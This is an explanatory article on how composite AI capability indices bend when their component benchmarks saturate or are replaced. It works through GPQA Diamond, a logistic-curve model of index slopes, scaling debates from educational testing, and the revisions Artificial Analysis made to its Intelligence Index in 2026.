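# Bends in composite AI capability indices when component benchmarks saturate

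## What a composite capability index is and why its components reach ceilings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks might be exam questions, broken programs to repair or spreadsheets to fill in, and the rule might be an answer key, a suite of automatic tests or a panel of graders. Testers run an AI model through the tasks and usually report the percentage it got right. Because the tasks stay the same, people can use the scores to compare models, even those released a year or two apart.

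A composite capability index merges several benchmark scores into one number per model. The benchmarks are its components, and the components and their weights at a given time are its basket. Publishers plot the number against time, and readers tend to take the slope as the speed of AI progress. That reading is safe only if the index adds no bends of its own, but it can add them, mainly because each component registers improvement for only a limited time.

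### GPQA Diamond from launch to retirement

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", in November 2023. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and skilled non-experts mostly get them wrong even with a search engine. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that expert validators answered correctly but at most one in three non-experts did. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

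*GPQA Diamond* (2026), from the testing company Vals AI, lists 138 results that the company obtained with one procedure. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, got 30.6%, not far above guessing. The table shows the later models that raised the record, except for a few that raised it only slightly.

| Model | Developer | Release | Score at Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 50.3% |
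| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 80.8% |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 84.1% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | 95.5% |

A line through these records is a frontier line, which shows the highest score any model has reached by each date. Publishers draw the same kind of line for composite indices. A new model that scores below the record does not change the line. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored 85.6%, below the record.

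Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the human expert validators at 81.2% and lists o3 as the first model to beat them, with 87.7%. Vals AI measured 84.1% for the same model. Testers' results often differ by a few points because their prompts and settings differ and a developer may change a model between announcement and release. A frontier line is therefore most informative when all its points come from one tester.

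The line in the table rose 23 points from May to December 2024, 15 over the next seven months, and 7 over the seven months after that. It then stopped rising. By 1 September 2026, no later model had beaten Gemini 3.1 Pro on Vals AI's list, which by then included GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1.

The models were still improving. Three days later Artificial Analysis (2026), which also tests models, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on its much broader index and described the frontier as moving quickly. On Vals AI's GPQA list, the same model is ninth, below Gemini 3.8 Flash, which costs less than a tenth as much per token. First and tenth place are 2.3 points apart, or four to five questions out of 198. A score near 95% on that many questions has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so chance alone could reorder much of the top ten.

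A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. There is no agreed cut-off, but the pseudonymous blogger datamager, who built a capability index as a private project, sets it where top models are expected to score above 90%. By that standard, GPQA Diamond was saturated by the end of 2025. Professional testers kept using it for longer. Vals AI has since archived it and no longer runs it on new models, and Artificial Analysis dropped it from its index in that September announcement.

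### Why the scores trace an S

As models improve, their scores on almost any benchmark should rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an article from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes three regimes. Models far too weak for the test all score at the level of random guessing. When a model's capability roughly matches the difficulty of the test, its score rises in proportion to its capability. Models far too strong for the test all score close to 100%.

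The spread of difficulty among the questions produces this shape. Suppose most questions in a test are about equally hard, with a few easier and a few harder. A weak model answers only the easy ones correctly, and a moderate improvement gains it little more. As models pass the level of the main group, they start getting dozens of new questions right at once, until only the few hardest remain. So even if capability grows at a steady pace, the score rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

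Epoch AI notes that a steep curve is a sign that the benchmark will saturate quickly, while a benchmark with a shallow curve can distinguish among a wider range of models. Test designers can make the curve shallower by mixing very easy and very hard questions, but if the number of questions stays the same, fewer of them fall near any given model's level, so that model's score is noisier.

### Why the ceiling lies below 100%

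The ceiling of a benchmark is the highest score it allows in practice, and headroom is the distance between the best model's score and that ceiling. If every question in GPQA Diamond were sound, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have had 4.5 points of headroom. Benchmarks usually contain some flawed questions, which make the true headroom smaller than it looks.

Wrong answer keys lower the achievable score the most, because a model that solves the problem correctly loses the point. If a tenth of the keys in a free-answer test are wrong, a perfect model scores about 90%.

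FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original and very hard mathematics problems, is the best-measured case. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and checking one is not much easier. Epoch AI first had experts recheck a random sample, and they found errors in about 5% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a new version, dated 12 June 2026, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

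Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate of the old version at 43% for the main set and 40% for a smaller set of the hardest problems. A model that solved everything on the old main set would therefore have scored around 57%, or somewhat more if some of the flawed problems still had usable answer keys. With a ceiling of 57%, a model that scored 50% had only about 7 points left to gain. Epoch AI now rescales such scores so that the highest reachable score counts as 100%, which raises a score of 50% to about 88%.

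A separate 42% figure, from the *AI Index Report 2026*, measures something else. The report gives rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% for nine older benchmarks, with the highest rate for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. But its chart labels these rates "Precision@50", which appears to be the share of bad questions among the fifty that a statistical method flagged as most suspicious. That would overstate the share in the whole benchmark, perhaps greatly.

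Ambiguous questions lower the ceiling in a similar way, since a model can choose a defensible reading that the question writer did not intend. Grading faults also lower it. Until September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave programs in one coding benchmark 60 seconds to run and counted correct code that took longer as a failure. Refusals lower it too, because some providers block certain questions and a blocked question earns no point. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says this may lower some scores but calls the effect immaterial.

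The ceiling on GPQA Diamond cannot be read directly from the scores. The highest result in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so very few answer keys can be out of a model's reach. More keys than that could still be wrong, because question writers make predictable mistakes and a model that is good at guessing what the writer was thinking can match a wrong key. Gains in the last few points may partly reflect that skill, which has little to do with chemistry.

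### Two families of index

GPQA Diamond was retired less than three years after it was published. A trend line that covers a longer period has to switch benchmarks, and composite indices do this in two ways.

A weighted-average index multiplies each component score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If a model scores 90% on one benchmark and 30% on another, and each has a weight of one half, the index is 60. Anyone can check the sum and see which component moved it. But the number is meaningful only relative to the set of benchmarks it includes. Replacing the 90% benchmark with a new one on which the same model scores 20% lowers the index to 25.

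A latent-scale index assumes that each model has a single unobserved quantity, its latent capability, that produces its scores on all the benchmarks. The publisher estimates this quantity for every model, along with the difficulty of every benchmark. School testing has worked this way for decades. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, has new questions every year, and its scoring adjusts for difficulty so that a harder version doesn't lower anyone's score. The index can compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models have results that connect those tests. The method's weak point is the assumption of a single capability, which Epoch AI concedes is an oversimplification. A model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre elsewhere will fit that assumption badly.

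The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Its November 2026 version combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Artificial Analysis has revised the set of evaluations many times since the index began in January 2024.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a latent-scale index that Epoch AI estimates from scores on 59 benchmarks and currently reports for 264 models. The scale has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

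The Progress Index is Artificial Analysis's own latent-scale index. The company presents it as a single scale that stays consistent over time, so that readers can compare models released years apart. Its *AI Trends* plots the Progress Index against time, rather than the better-known Intelligence Index.

### When the line bends

The top score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index was 69 in August 2025, when GPT-5 was new, and 61 about a year later. datamager noticed the drop while trying to work out how much better the best model had become. OpenAI had gone from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in that time, and no one thinks the best models had got worse. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had added harder benchmarks to the index. This change is easy to notice because it lowered the top score when we would expect it to rise.

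The causes of other bends are harder to judge. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. The models may well be the cause, since the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The evaluator METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete, also began to grow faster that year. But a latent scale is an estimate, so a bend can also come from the way the scale is estimated. Any flattening, steepening or jump in an index could therefore reflect a change in the models or in the index itself.

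Developers and enterprise buyers closely follow Artificial Analysis's rankings, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, which also notes that AI companies had long cited several of the index's component benchmarks in their marketing. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by an Artificial Analysis co-founder, reports that Anthropic, Google and NVIDIA have referred to the company when releasing models. The co-founder also used a chart of model releases to argue that claims of a slowdown are exaggerated.

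Forecasters rely especially heavily on the slope. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind extrapolated a latent capability scale to make a rough forecast. They also proposed monitoring it for a sudden acceleration, which could be an early sign that AI systems had begun to automate AI research. In simulations on synthetic data, their method reliably detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. The simulated acceleration was a real change in the rate of progress with a single clear starting point, so the result doesn't show how often the method would mistake a bend caused by the index itself for a real acceleration.

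## How a weighted average flattens while capability rises steadily

If AI models improve at a constant pace for several years and a publisher averages their scores on the same four benchmarks throughout, the average will still level off as the benchmarks saturate. Short algebra shows when this happens and how sharply. It also covers the less familiar case in which the average starts rising faster even though the models have not sped up.

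### The two factors in the slope

Epoch AI describes each benchmark by two numbers, a difficulty and a steepness. Write θ for a model's latent capability, D_b for the difficulty of benchmark b and α_b for its steepness. The expected score is then

s_b = σ(α_b(θ − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes one half at x = 0. A model whose capability equals the difficulty therefore scores 50%. The steepness sets how much capability the climb takes: the score goes from 10% to 90% over 4.4/α units. With a steepness of 0.2, that is 22 units.

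With w_b as the weight of benchmark b, a weighted-average index is

I = Σ w_b s_b

If the weights sum to 100, the index runs from 0 to 100.

When capability rises by a small amount, the score on benchmark b rises by α_b s_b(1 − s_b) times that amount. The factor s(1 − s) peaks at 0.25, when the score is 50%. It is 0.09 at a score of 90%, about 0.05 at 95% and 0.01 at 99%. So a benchmark on which the best model scores 95% registers progress at less than a fifth of its peak rate. Adding up the components gives the slope of the index over time:

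slope of I = (rate of change of θ) × G(θ), with G(θ) = Σ w_b α_b s_b(1 − s_b)

G(θ) is the sensitivity of the index, the number of index points that one more unit of capability adds. The slope of the index is this sensitivity times the rate of capability growth, so it can fall because capability grows more slowly, because the sensitivity drops, or both.

There is a serious case that the bends reflect a real slowdown in AI capability. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) treats capability as a combination of S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning, and predicts a plateau in the near future. Its S-shaped curve had by far the lowest error of the three shapes it compared. But the paper measured that error on the same small set of AI models it used to fit the curves, so the result is weak evidence about future progress.

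Two months later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested trends on models left out of the curve fitting. Three of its four measures had sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, and a straight line was the best fit for the fourth. None of the candidate curves was designed to level off, although one could bend to a lower slope. So progress in θ need not be steady, and it seems to have sped up recently. The examples below hold the rate of progress constant so that every bend comes from G.

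### Four benchmarks and equal steps

This example uses four equally weighted benchmarks with difficulties 110, 120, 130 and 140, each with a steepness of 0.2. The table shows a series of models, each ten units more capable than the last.

| Capability | Difficulty 110 | Difficulty 120 | Difficulty 130 | Difficulty 140 | Index | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 50% | 12% | 2% | 0.2% | 16 | |
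| 120 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% | 38 | 22 |
| 130 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 62 | 24 |
| 140 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% | 50% | 84 | 22 |
| 150 | 100% | 99.8% | 98% | 88% | 96.5 | 12.5 |
| 160 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 98% | 99.5 | 3 |

The index rises by 22, 24 and 22 points in the first three steps, which is nearly a straight line, and then by 12.5 and 3 in the next two. If each step takes a year, progress appears to nearly halve and then almost stop, even though capability rises by ten units every year.

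The index's sensitivity, the number of points it gains per unit of capability, falls from 2.4 at capability 130 to 1.9 at 140, 0.6 at 150 and 0.1 at 160. The drop begins before the basket looks exhausted. At capability 140 the best model still gets only half of the hardest benchmark right, but the index has already lost over a fifth of its sensitivity because the other three components have little left to add.

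A slope of about 6 points a year could also come from models at capability 130 whose progress had slowed to 2.6 units a year, but the index would then be 62, not 96.5. As long as the basket stays fixed, the level of the index shows roughly how sensitive it still is to capability gains.

The flattening does not depend on the exact shape of the S. Epoch AI also tried a much cruder curve, which stays at zero, rises in a straight line and then stays at 100%. It fitted real benchmark scores about as well as the logistic curve, explaining 86.8% of the variance against 86.4%. If each benchmark in the example followed such a line, with the same slope at its midpoint as the logistic curve, the index would gain 25, 25, 25, 12.5 and 0 points. It would flatten in the same place, but with sharper corners.

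### Replacing the easy components

Publishers respond to flattening by swapping in harder tests. Suppose that when capability reaches 140, the publisher drops the benchmarks with difficulties 110 and 120 and adds two with difficulties 150 and 160. The model whose index was 84 now scores 88%, 50%, 12% and 2% on the four components, and its index falls to 38.

The next model, at capability 150, scores 62. It gains 24 points, whereas it would have gained 12.5 under the old basket. The swap therefore lowers the line by 46 points on the day of the change and makes it steeper afterwards, and neither effect comes from the models. The steeper slope is easier to miss, because it remains even when a publisher hides the drop, for instance by starting a new chart.

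Real index revisions follow the same pattern. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.0 of its index, the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench because it no longer separated the best models well enough, and replaced two other components with harder versions.

### Spacing, steepness, ceilings and weights

The example is unusually simple, so the next table varies one feature at a time and shows how many index points each ten-unit step adds. Capability still rises at a constant pace in every row.

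| Basket | 110 to 120 | 120 to 130 | 130 to 140 | 140 to 150 | 150 to 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 22.0 | 24.1 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
| Difficulties 110, 120, 150, 160 | 19.1 | 12.5 | 5.8 | 12.5 | 19.1 |
| Difficulties 120, 150, 150, 150 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 28.9 | 28.6 |
| Steepness 0.1 | 17.1 | 19.0 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 6.6 |
| Ceiling of 95% on every component | 20.9 | 22.9 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 2.8 |
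| Weights 40, 30, 20, 10 from easiest to hardest | 28.8 | 24.1 | 15.1 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Weights 10, 20, 30, 40 from easiest to hardest | 15.1 | 24.1 | 28.8 | 18.6 | 4.6 |

When benchmark difficulties are unevenly spaced, the index's growth slows and then recovers. With a gap between difficulties 120 and 150, models in the middle have nearly mastered the two easy benchmarks but cannot yet do much on the hard ones, so the gain per step falls to 5.8 points before climbing back to 19.1. A commentator would probably report that progress had stalled and, two years later, that there had been a breakthrough.

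The basket with three benchmarks at difficulty 150 shows how an index can bend upward. Up to capability 140, only the benchmark at 120 contributes much, and the index gains about 10 points a step. Then the three at 150 enter the steep part of their curves together, and the gain almost triples. This could easily happen in practice. Benchmark designers target what the best current models find hard, so tests published in the same year may well have similar difficulties. If a publisher adds several of them at once, the index will accelerate when models approach that difficulty.

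The index flattens less when benchmark curves are shallow. With a steepness of 0.1, each benchmark takes 44 units of capability to climb from 10% to 90%, and the last step still adds 6.6 points to the index instead of 3, though the earlier steps add less. Steep curves make the flattening sharper and can turn the line into a staircase. With a steepness of 0.5 and the original difficulties, the index gains about 15 points as capability rises from 117.5 to 122.5, but only about 10 over the next five units, because models by then have little left to gain on one benchmark and have barely started on the next.

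A 95% ceiling on every component shrinks every gain by a twentieth, which changes the shape of the line very little, but it makes the remaining headroom look larger than it is. A model at capability 150 scores 91.7, which seems to leave more than 8 points when the real headroom is 3.3. A low ceiling on a single component does more harm, especially on the hardest one, which should keep the index rising after the others saturate. If only the benchmark at difficulty 140 has a ceiling, at 60%, roughly the same as the old FrontierMath's, the last three steps add 18, 9 and 2 points.

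Guessing also narrows a benchmark's usable range, from the bottom. Random answers score about 25% on a four-option test such as GPQA Diamond, which leaves only three quarters of the range to measure capability. A component with guessing rate g and ceiling c can therefore move the index by only (c − g) times its nominal weight. A publisher can correct for this by subtracting g from the score and dividing by c − g, as Epoch AI did for the coding benchmark WeirdML.

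The two rows with unequal weights use the same four benchmarks and the same models. When the easy tests carry most of the weight, the line slows down from the second step onward. When the hard tests carry most of it, the line speeds up until capability 140. Two publishers could therefore disagree about whether AI progress was accelerating even if all their measurements were identical. Artificial Analysis also uses unequal weights, giving 15% to AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and penalises made-up answers, and 10% to HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 reasoning and knowledge questions.

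### When the line stays straight

When capability rises at a constant rate, the index line is straight wherever G(θ) is constant. G is the sum of the components' contributions, w_b α_b s_b(1 − s_b), each of which forms a hump centred on that component's difficulty. The area under each hump equals the component's weight, so a benchmark with a weight of 25 adds 25 index points in total, and its steepness determines only the range of capability over which it adds them. The line is therefore straight where the overlapping humps add up to a constant.

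When components have equal weights, steepness and spacing, the unevenness in the slope can be calculated exactly, and it shrinks very quickly as the humps overlap more. With a steepness of 0.2 and benchmarks every 10 units, the slope in the middle of a long row varies by 0.2% either way. The variation rises to about 4% with benchmarks every 15 units, 14% with every 20, and about half with every 30. As a rule of thumb, the gap between neighbouring difficulties should be no more than two thirds of the range over which one benchmark climbs from 10% to 90%. Where gaps are unequal, a component that covers a wider gap needs a proportionally larger weight and a shallower curve.

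An index that rises steadily over a wide range of capability is less precise within a narrow one. *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test* (Lord, 1952) describes this trade-off for single tests, and it holds for baskets of benchmarks too. Four benchmarks at difficulty 130 would give the index a sensitivity of 5 points per unit at capability 130, about twice that of the staggered basket. That index would rank this year's models better but would be worse at showing a trend over five years.

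An index bends at its upper end even when its benchmarks are evenly spaced in difficulty. With benchmarks 10 units apart, the slope is about 4% too low when the best model scores 12% on the hardest one, a quarter too low at 50%, and three quarters too low at 88%. To keep the line straight, a publisher must add a harder benchmark while the best models still do badly on the hardest existing one, long before it saturates.

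The number of harder benchmarks an index needs each year is the yearly rise in capability divided by the gap in difficulty between benchmarks. If capability rises 10 units a year and benchmarks sit 10 units apart, the index needs one harder benchmark every year. If progress doubles, it needs two. Epoch AI simulated a failure to keep this pace. The difficulty of new benchmarks rose in step with capability until capability growth suddenly sped up, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at its old pace.

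Suppose the hardest component starts 10 units above the best model, and capability then climbs 20 units a year, twice its old rate, while the hardest difficulty climbs 10. Leaving aside the jumps when components join, the slope of a weighted average doubles at first. After a year, when the models have caught up with the hardest test, it is about one and a half times the old slope. After two years it is about half the old slope, so the average can appear to show a slowdown even though the models are still improving at the faster rate.

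Real benchmarks saturate at different times. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracks the best scores on major benchmarks from 2020 to 2025 and finds that they passed 90% on different dates. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 highly saturated, including 43% of those released in the previous 24 months.

That figure probably overstates the problem. The rating depends on whether the top five models differ by more than chance, and the default setting treats a test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. A 198-question test counts as 14 questions, so almost any lead looks like chance. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that top models can bunch together at a low score, which they call stagnation, and that such a benchmark may later separate models again. Still, if even a quarter of benchmarks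 saturate within two years, a publisher has to keep revising its basket.

Adding harder benchmarks on time solves only part of the problem, because an average of percentages can never exceed 100. If the publisher of the four-benchmark index replaces the easiest component with a harder one after every ten units of progress, the index climbs from 38 to 62, drops back to 38, and repeats the cycle. It rises clearly between revisions, but its published level shows no long-term increase.

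The index also flattens if the publisher keeps all the old benchmarks, because the mastered components take up a growing share of the weight. If the publisher starts from the original basket at capability 130 and adds one harder benchmark per step, the index reads 62, 70, 75 and 78. A running total would keep rising in a straight line, since each new benchmark would add its own 25 points and the scale would have no maximum. Publishers who want both a bounded number and a long straight line have to convert scores between versions or estimate latent capability directly.

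### Whether capability has a unit

All of these examples assume that the step from 110 to 120 is as large as the step from 140 to 150. Capability has no natural unit, so nobody can directly compare the sizes of two gains. A sceptic can therefore reject the whole description and argue that growth in capability may really have slowed after 140, and that the index recorded this correctly.

The mathematics supports this objection. If we replace the scale θ with φ = h(θ), where h is any increasing function, and adjust the curves to match, every predicted score stays the same. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) gives one such conversion, which turns any latent trait into a number between 0 and 1 that is spread evenly over the population. Progress that is steady on one of these scales can be uneven on another. In the slope formula, the scores determine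 the product of the two factors, and the choice of scale determines how that product is split between them.

Testing specialists have argued about this for decades. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) reports average scores from a large American testing programme that draws all its questions from a single bank. Reading scores rise 14.7 points between second and third grade but only 1.9 between eighth and ninth. Either older children learn much less in a year, or the scale compresses differences at the upper end. Using data on almost 99,000 pupils from one southern state, Ballou looked for a rescaling that would make the typical mathematics gain equal in every grade, and a gently curved function was enough. To keep their rank between second and third grade, pupils at the 90th percentile had to gain about as much as pupils at the 10th on the original scale, but almost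 eight times as much on the new one.

A sceptic could use the four-benchmark index itself as the scale of capability, and then by definition the index would never flatten at constant progress. *Some Latent Trait Models*, an early textbook chapter on models of this kind, explains that the curve for one test is a matter of convention, because choosing it defines the scale. Once that curve is fixed, the curve for any other test has to come from data.

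On the sceptic's scale, a fifth benchmark with difficulty 160 would score 2% at an index of 84, 12% at 96.5, 50% at 99.5 and 88% at 99.9. Each harder benchmark's score would rise almost entirely within an even narrower range just below 100. On the θ scale, all the benchmark curves have the same shape and differ only in position and width. This is an empirical claim, which could be false for real benchmarks. The zero and unit of θ are arbitrary, but changing them doesn't affect which steps are equal.

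Ballou also describes a method, which measurement theorists call conjoint measurement, for comparing gains without assuming any particular curve. Two gains are equal if the same increase in difficulty cancels both. In the example, a model at 110 scores 12% on the benchmark with difficulty 120, and a model at 120 also scores 12% on the benchmark with difficulty 130. Models at 130 and 140 score 88% on those two benchmarks, respectively. Replacing the first benchmark with the second cancels both gains, so the step from 110 to 120 equals the step from 130 to 140. If the same holds for every other pair of benchmarks, the steps are equal in a sense that does not depend on the logistic function.

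Ballou thinks real test data are very unlikely to meet these conditions exactly, and it is hard to tell how close they come. Benchmarks of unequal steepness need a more elaborate version of the argument. Other standards may also be reasonable. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, found that harder questions also had steeper curves in all six data sets he examined, and he showed that a change of scale could remove the pattern. Ballou reproduces one such transformation from Lord, which counts a step well above the middle of the scale about three times as much as a step somewhat below the middle. If the same pattern holds for AI benchmarks, the transformed scale would make recent progress look faster than θ does.

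Ballou gives the example of a factory rating its workers. A measurement theorist derives a scale from the output of each worker on each machine. An engineer with a stopwatch derives another from the share of time each worker spends working. One scale is the logarithm of the other, and both are legitimate because they capture different facts about the workers.

AI capability can also be measured in time. Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon grows exponentially with estimated capability, so the steady rise Epoch AI measured, 0.55 capability units a year, corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times longer each year. Someone who measures capability in hours of work will call the same history an explosion. Epoch AI says that a 10-point jump on its index should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. It also makes the safer claim that other things people care about need not be linear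 in the index.

The case against a saturated index does not depend on resolving this dispute. The fall from 84 to 38 happens to one model on one day, so no choice of scale can explain it. Between the models at 140 and 150, the old basket gains 12.5 points while the revised one gains 24. These are differences between observed scores, so they do not depend on the unit chosen for capability. The comparison cannot prove that progress was steady, but it does show that the old basket had become about half as responsive as the new one to the same improvement. The old basket responded less because three of its four benchmarks were already at 88% or higher before the step began.

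## How Artificial Analysis rebuilds its Intelligence Index

Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, released in January 2026, had ten evaluations. By October, Artificial Analysis had dropped six and replaced the other four with corrected or harder successors, according to the version history published with its methodology. It released version 5.0 on 27 October and made a small grading fix in November, which produced the current version, 5.0.1.

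### The current basket

Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, each worth 25%. The last column shows the best score that Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured on each evaluation when it launched version 5.

| Category | Evaluation | Content | Weight | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 tasks from simulated business projects | 15% | 1812 Elo |
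| | AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows across business apps | 5% | 78% |
| | GDP.pdf | 100 questions about long professional documents | 5% | 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | 15% | 46% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% | 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 research workflows in a terminal | 15% | 63% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 research-level physics problems | 10% | 72% |
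| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 factual questions | 15% | 48 net points |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 expert-written questions | 10% | 68% |

The index has two components from AA-Omniscience. The share of correct answers counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. The hallucination rate is how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted it did not know.

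Claude Opus 5.5 led the index at launch with 58 points, though it came first on only three of the nine evaluations. Without AA-Omniscience, the best scores in the table add up to 52 of a possible 85 points, and they come from six different models. A model that matched all of these scores could still gain 33 points on these evaluations, though faulty tasks may make some of those points unreachable. Most of the best scores are in the steep middle of the S-curve, where an evaluation responds most strongly to progress.

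Scoring rules create some of this headroom. An answer in GDP.pdf earns credit only if it meets every criterion, and a FrontierCode submission that fails any essential check scores zero. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit unless the model breaks a rule set by the task. When Artificial Analysis added this evaluation in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% but completed every objective in only 41.6% of the workflows. Counting only fully completed workflows would have lowered the model's component score by 27 points and its index score by 1.3 points.

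### Removing a component

Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the saturated IFBench in June, with version 4.1. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about things like counting and formatting. Artificial Analysis then dropped GPQA Diamond in September, with version 4.2.

GPQA Diamond had a 6% weight in the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on it, so the remaining 3.7 points could have added at most 0.2 points to the index. The component also barely affected the ranking, since the 2.3-point gap between first and tenth place on Vals AI's list would have been worth 0.14 index points.

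The removal was a small part of version 4.2, however. The published weights of 4.1 and 4.2 show that 34 of the 100 points of weight moved from one component to another, and GPQA Diamond supplied only six of them. Most of the others came from three evaluations that stayed in the index:

- GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents and spreadsheets for 44 occupations, went from 20% to 10%.
- τ³-Banking, a simulation of customer support at a bank, went from 14% to 5%.
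- Terminal-Bench went from 16% to 10%.

The new components AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf received 25 points between them. Most of the revision consisted of changes other than the removal of a saturated test.

Saturation doesn't explain every removal. GDPval-AA was the heaviest component in June and had left the index by the end of October. Artificial Analysis listed it among the removals in version 5 without giving a specific reason. Its tasks are public, so dropping it helped raise the share of private tests.

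### Replacing a component with a harder successor

The index has used three versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark from Stanford University, the Laude Institute and open-source contributors. In its tasks, a model types commands into a terminal to do things like repair software or train a small model. The table is based on Artificial Analysis's methodology.

| Version | Tasks | Step limit | Time in the index |
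|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 44 | 100 | 2 September 2025 to 15 June 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 250 | 16 June to 6 September 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 500 | since 7 September 2026 |

Terminal-Bench Hard lasted more than nine months and its successor less than three. The current version may not last long either. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in the version 4.3 announcement, 59.1%. Seven weeks later, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached 67%.

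The company describes both successors as harder, but version 2.1 also allowed more steps and removed a cap on the text a model could read, which makes any given task easier. Version 4.0 adjusted the time and computing power for each task. Artificial Analysis explained in its post on X that it changed the harness at the same time. The harness is the software that passes the model's commands to the terminal and returns the results. If a model scored lower on 4.0 than on 2.1, it would be impossible to tell from the two scores alone how much of the difference came from harder tasks, new limits or the new harness.

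### Cutting the easy questions

A publisher can also keep a benchmark and discard the questions that every leading model gets right. CritPt contains 70 unpublished, research-level physics problems. In January 2026, the best model solved 11.5% of them, according to VentureBeat. By October, seven frontier models had each solved the same 30 problems in all five attempts. For version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis dropped those 30 and kept the other 40.

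With 40 problems instead of 70, each problem counts for 2.5 points instead of 1.4, so solving one more raises a model's score on the component 1.75 times as much. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the 40 remaining problems and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models also solved all 30 removed problems, they would score 84% and about 69% on the full set, a gap of 15 points.

Suppose each of the seven models had a 95% chance of solving a given problem on each attempt. All 35 attempts would succeed only about 17% of the time, so the problem would probably stay in the subset. Artificial Analysis therefore removed few problems other than those these models were almost certain to solve, and some of the 40 "hard" problems may be fairly easy for them.

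Removing these problems makes the benchmark less informative about weaker models. A model that can solve ten of the removed problems and none of the others would score 14% on the full set and zero on the subset. The subset is better for ranking the best models of October 2026 but worse for measuring progress since 2024.

The company made other changes along with the cut. Models previously had to answer without tools, but they now work on the problems for up to 50 turns with Python. A revision of CritPt had also corrected errors in the problems. The jump from 11.5% to 72% therefore reflects better models, better tools and a revised test, while the cut works in the opposite direction.

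Artificial Analysis rebuilt AA-Omniscience in a similar way, halving it from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It filtered out saturated questions, removed 600 it had previously published, corrected errors and wrote new questions. Scores fell by a mean of 2 points and a median of 0.6. The drop was small given how many easy questions were removed, presumably because the corrections and new questions offset some of the effect.

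### Changing the weights

Reweighting is the least visible operation, because it can change the index while every component score stays the same. In the AA-Omniscience results that VentureBeat reported in January, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 88%, while Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 58%. Changing the weights given to accuracy and hallucination could therefore change which model scores higher.

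In version 4.0, accuracy and non-hallucination each had a weight of 6.25%, and together they gave Claude 5.3 index points and Gemini 4.1. Since version 4.2, Artificial Analysis has weighted accuracy at 10% and non-hallucination at 5%. With the same results, Claude would earn 6.4 points and Gemini 6.0, so Claude's lead on these two components would shrink by two thirds.

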